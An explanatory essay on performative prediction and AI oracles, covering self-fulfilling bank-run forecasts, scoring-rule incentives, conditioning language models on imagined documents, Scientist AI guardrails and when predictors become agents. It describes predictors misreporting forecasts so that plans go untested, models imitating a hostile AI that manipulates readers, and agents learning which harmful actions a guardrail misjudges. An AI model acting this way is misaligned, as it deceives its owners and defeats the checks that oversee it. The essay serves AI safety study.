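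Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the name *performative prediction* in 2020 for forecasts that influence what they forecast. Such forecasts are common. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) mentions the property website Zillow, whose estimates of house prices affect sale prices.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a bank run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once because they fear that the bank will fail. A newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast of the chance of a run, and readers take it into account when they decide whether to withdraw their own money. If the newspaper publishes a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

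$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

A forecast is accurate only if it is still right after people have read it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. Such a forecast is a *fixed point*, and here there are three. The table compares them with a fourth forecast that isn't accurate:

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Average log loss, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.47 |
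| 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.36 |

The forecast of 97% is slightly wrong, but it has the lowest log loss because publishing it makes the outcome so much more certain that the drop in irreducible uncertainty outweighs the error. A predictor that chose its forecast to minimise log loss would therefore publish 97% and probably cause a run, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and left the bank fairly safe.

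The record of an adviser that made self-fulfilling predictions would look excellent. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out that a history of accuracy usually counts in a forecaster's favour, but that some true predictions deserve criticism because making them caused them to come true.

Log loss rewards honesty only if forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research on scoring rules assumes they don't, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in a 1956 paper. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that changing the scoring rule can't fully solve the problem, because for every rule that strictly rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect events, there is a situation where they do and an inaccurate forecast scores better than the only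 accurate one.

For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with them might forecast badly where accuracy earns little reward. No rule can keep forecasts this close to the truth when there are three or more possible outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 situations with five outcomes, using a version of the Brier score. The average error in the best-scoring forecasts was about the same as the error in a 57% forecast for a yes-or-no event with a true chance of 50%. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs rules that discourage manipulation, but only within a particular model of yes-or-no forecasts.

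A more promising approach is to change how the system arrives at its forecast. It can treat the current chance of a run as given, match its forecast to that chance, see how readers respond, and repeat. If the newspaper starts at 50%, the true chance is 47.6%, which becomes the next forecast, and the forecasts gradually fall to 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise to 90%. The final forecast matches the true chance, and the system never picks a future because it is easier to predict. But the chance of a run then depends on an arbitrary starting point, which is close to the random choice that worried Demski's intern.

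Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasts can always be accurate in the sense that they pass multicalibration tests after people have reacted to them. This holds even if small changes in the forecast cause sudden jumps in behaviour. An efficient procedure can learn to make such forecasts, though it may have to choose some of them at random.

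However, Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be as uninformative as possible. Suppose a published forecast of 50% divides a bank's customers so evenly that a run happens half the time, while a forecast of 0% calms everybody and a forecast of 100% makes a run certain. Publishing 50% every time would pass every test, but its log loss would be one bit per forecast. A forecast of 0% would also be accurate, with no loss, and the bank would survive.

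Using forecasts to choose between plans can also give the predictor an incentive to misreport. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B a 5% chance, and the owner always follows the plan with the higher forecast. The predictor is scored only on the plan the owner follows. If it reports both chances accurately, the owner follows plan A, and the average log loss is 0.97 bits. If it gives plan A only a 4% chance, the owner follows plan B and never tests the false forecast for plan A. The average loss is then only 0.29 bits, because plan B's failure is so predictable.

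Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this kind of incentive in a 2010 paper, which Oesterheld and colleagues cite along with a later proposal that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. Random choices give every forecast some chance of being tested, but the decision-maker occasionally has to carry out a bad plan.

Another option is to ask the adviser what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This removes the incentive to influence events, but the owner wants to know what will happen once they have acted on the advice.

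A real predictor might not exploit these incentives. If developers train it only on records of events that it couldn't have influenced, training never rewards it for influencing anything. The risk is greater if it keeps learning after people start to rely on its answers. Training would then reinforce whatever kinds of answer had a low loss, including those that came true because people acted on them, even if no part of the system was searching for such answers.

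### Asking for a better author's work

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to use a predictor that doesn't require it to judge plans. They treat a large language model as a predictor of what will appear on the internet and give it the beginning of a document that would be useful if it were real. The model then predicts the rest. They call this *conditioning*, because the prediction is conditional on that beginning existing.

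They tried this with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution, which is a reasonable guess about what an article with that title would contain. When they added the words "ARC Technical Report", after an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution and began to outline it. A user could similarly ask for a bridge design by an engineer better than any now living, or for research from the year 2050.

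This addresses the shortage of good proposals, because the imagined author has to come up with the plan. It may also reduce the risk of choosing a plan because its forecast is wrong, since the owner can read a few documents instead of comparing forecasts for a million plans. But the predictor still only predicts what the document will look like. Hubinger and colleagues emphasise that a report that claims to solve a problem may not solve it, and may not even be the model's best attempt. The model might also predict that a document with such a title is most likely a joke or a work of fiction. Dates, web addresses and other signs that the document is genuine could help prevent this.

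An imagined author can't provide new evidence either, because any measurements in the document are invented. If the predictor gives a drug a 50% chance of working, about half of its predicted reports of next year's trial will describe a success. If the owner asked for twenty reports and believed the most encouraging one, they would again be selecting errors. The method is more useful for mathematics or software, where a person or a program can check the result.

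The most serious danger comes from asking the predictor for work much better than people are likely to produce. Suppose it assigns a 1-in-1,000,000 chance that people will publish a full solution to some problem next year, and a 1-in-100,000 chance that a hostile AI will publish something that looks like one in order to manipulate readers. If the prompt implies that one of these documents exists, the AI is ten times as likely to be its author, so about 91% of the time the predictor will write what it expects from a hostile AI. The same small possibility would hardly matter for an ordinary research paper, because people publish those every day.

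Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with chess. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game most likely came from two exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. They add that the predictor doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous in this way. A person would also be a bad adviser if they did their best to write what a hostile superintelligence would write.

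The predictor will imitate hostile AI systems if they are likely to exist, so the method is fairly safe only when there is less need for it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want to ask for work that people would produce in a world without advanced AI, and to keep the requests plausible. They think careful conditioning is the safest known way to get "human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from such models, a much more modest aim than superintelligence.

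This method can also produce self-fulfilling predictions. If a model continuing its own output starts to predict that it is the author, almost any continuation is correct, because whatever it predicts becomes what the author wrote. In one test, GPT-3.5 ended an article about AI by attributing it to "an AI writer". Hubinger and colleagues think developers will have to solve the basic version of this problem anyway, since a model that predicts only itself is of little use. They are more worried about a model that starts to predict dangerous AI systems, or to account for how its predictions affect the world.

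### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of predictor in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They want it to explain the world instead of imitating people or trying to please them. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, the same year to develop the idea.

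Such a system would estimate the truth of claims directly, so it wouldn't depend on imagining a trustworthy author. It is also meant to track its own uncertainty. If several theories fit the data but predict different outcomes for a plan, it should give the plan a moderate probability of success, not 99%. In the example of the million plans, this could bring the forecasts for the 110 candidates down towards the correct 9%. But if every theory on its list had the same flaw, the system would still be confident in wrong forecasts.

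The drug example would remain difficult. One theory might imply that 30% of patients would recover if everyone took the drug, and another that 80% would. Both could fit the records perfectly, so the system's answer would depend on how plausible it considered each theory to begin with. It could help its owner design the trial that would best distinguish between the theories, but people would have to run it.

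Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. An agent would propose an action, and the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Having the agent search for plans solves the problem of finding them, but it increases the danger that the search will select harmful actions the guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes 1 in 10,000 harmful actions. If its errors were independent, an agent that submitted 10,000 different harmful actions would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. A clever agent could do better by learning which kinds of action the guardrail tends to misjudge. The guardrail's safety therefore depends on its error rate, how many attempts it allows, and how hard the agent tries to get past it.

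### When the combination becomes an agent

If the owner thinks of a plan, asks for a forecast and decides what to do, the owner is the agent and the predictor is a tool, however good the forecast is.

A predictive model combined with a search for candidate plans becomes an agent once a program ranks the forecast outcomes and uses that ranking to choose what to do. The program can be very short, because most of the difficulty is in forecasting and in finding good candidates. Richens and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, that a predictive model can be extracted from any sufficiently competent agent.

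Final approval by a person changes this less than it seems to. Choosing one plan from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no decisions, since 2^20 is about a million. If a program makes that choice and a person then accepts or rejects the result, the person adds only one more decision. A veto can still stop an obviously terrible plan. But the person can't easily tell whether the program chose a plan because it works or because it looks good on camera, and never sees the plans the program rejected.

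A predictor can also become an agent without a separate search program. In the online discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos, one commenter argued that even an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, can act by giving whatever answers lead people to do what it wants. Another replied that such a system would be an agent acting through its answers, not an oracle. The bank-run example supports this reply. A system that publishes 97% because this makes the future easier to predict is choosing an action for its consequences, with low log loss as its goal. A system that gradually matches its forecasts to what readers do may also cause a run, but it doesn't choose the run over the alternative.

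A predictor can also behave like an agent when it predicts one. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a pure predictor would never try to turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do so. If a program automatically carried out each step the predictor expected an imagined author to propose, the whole system would pursue that author's goals for as long as the predictions were accurate, even though nobody had given the predictor any goals.
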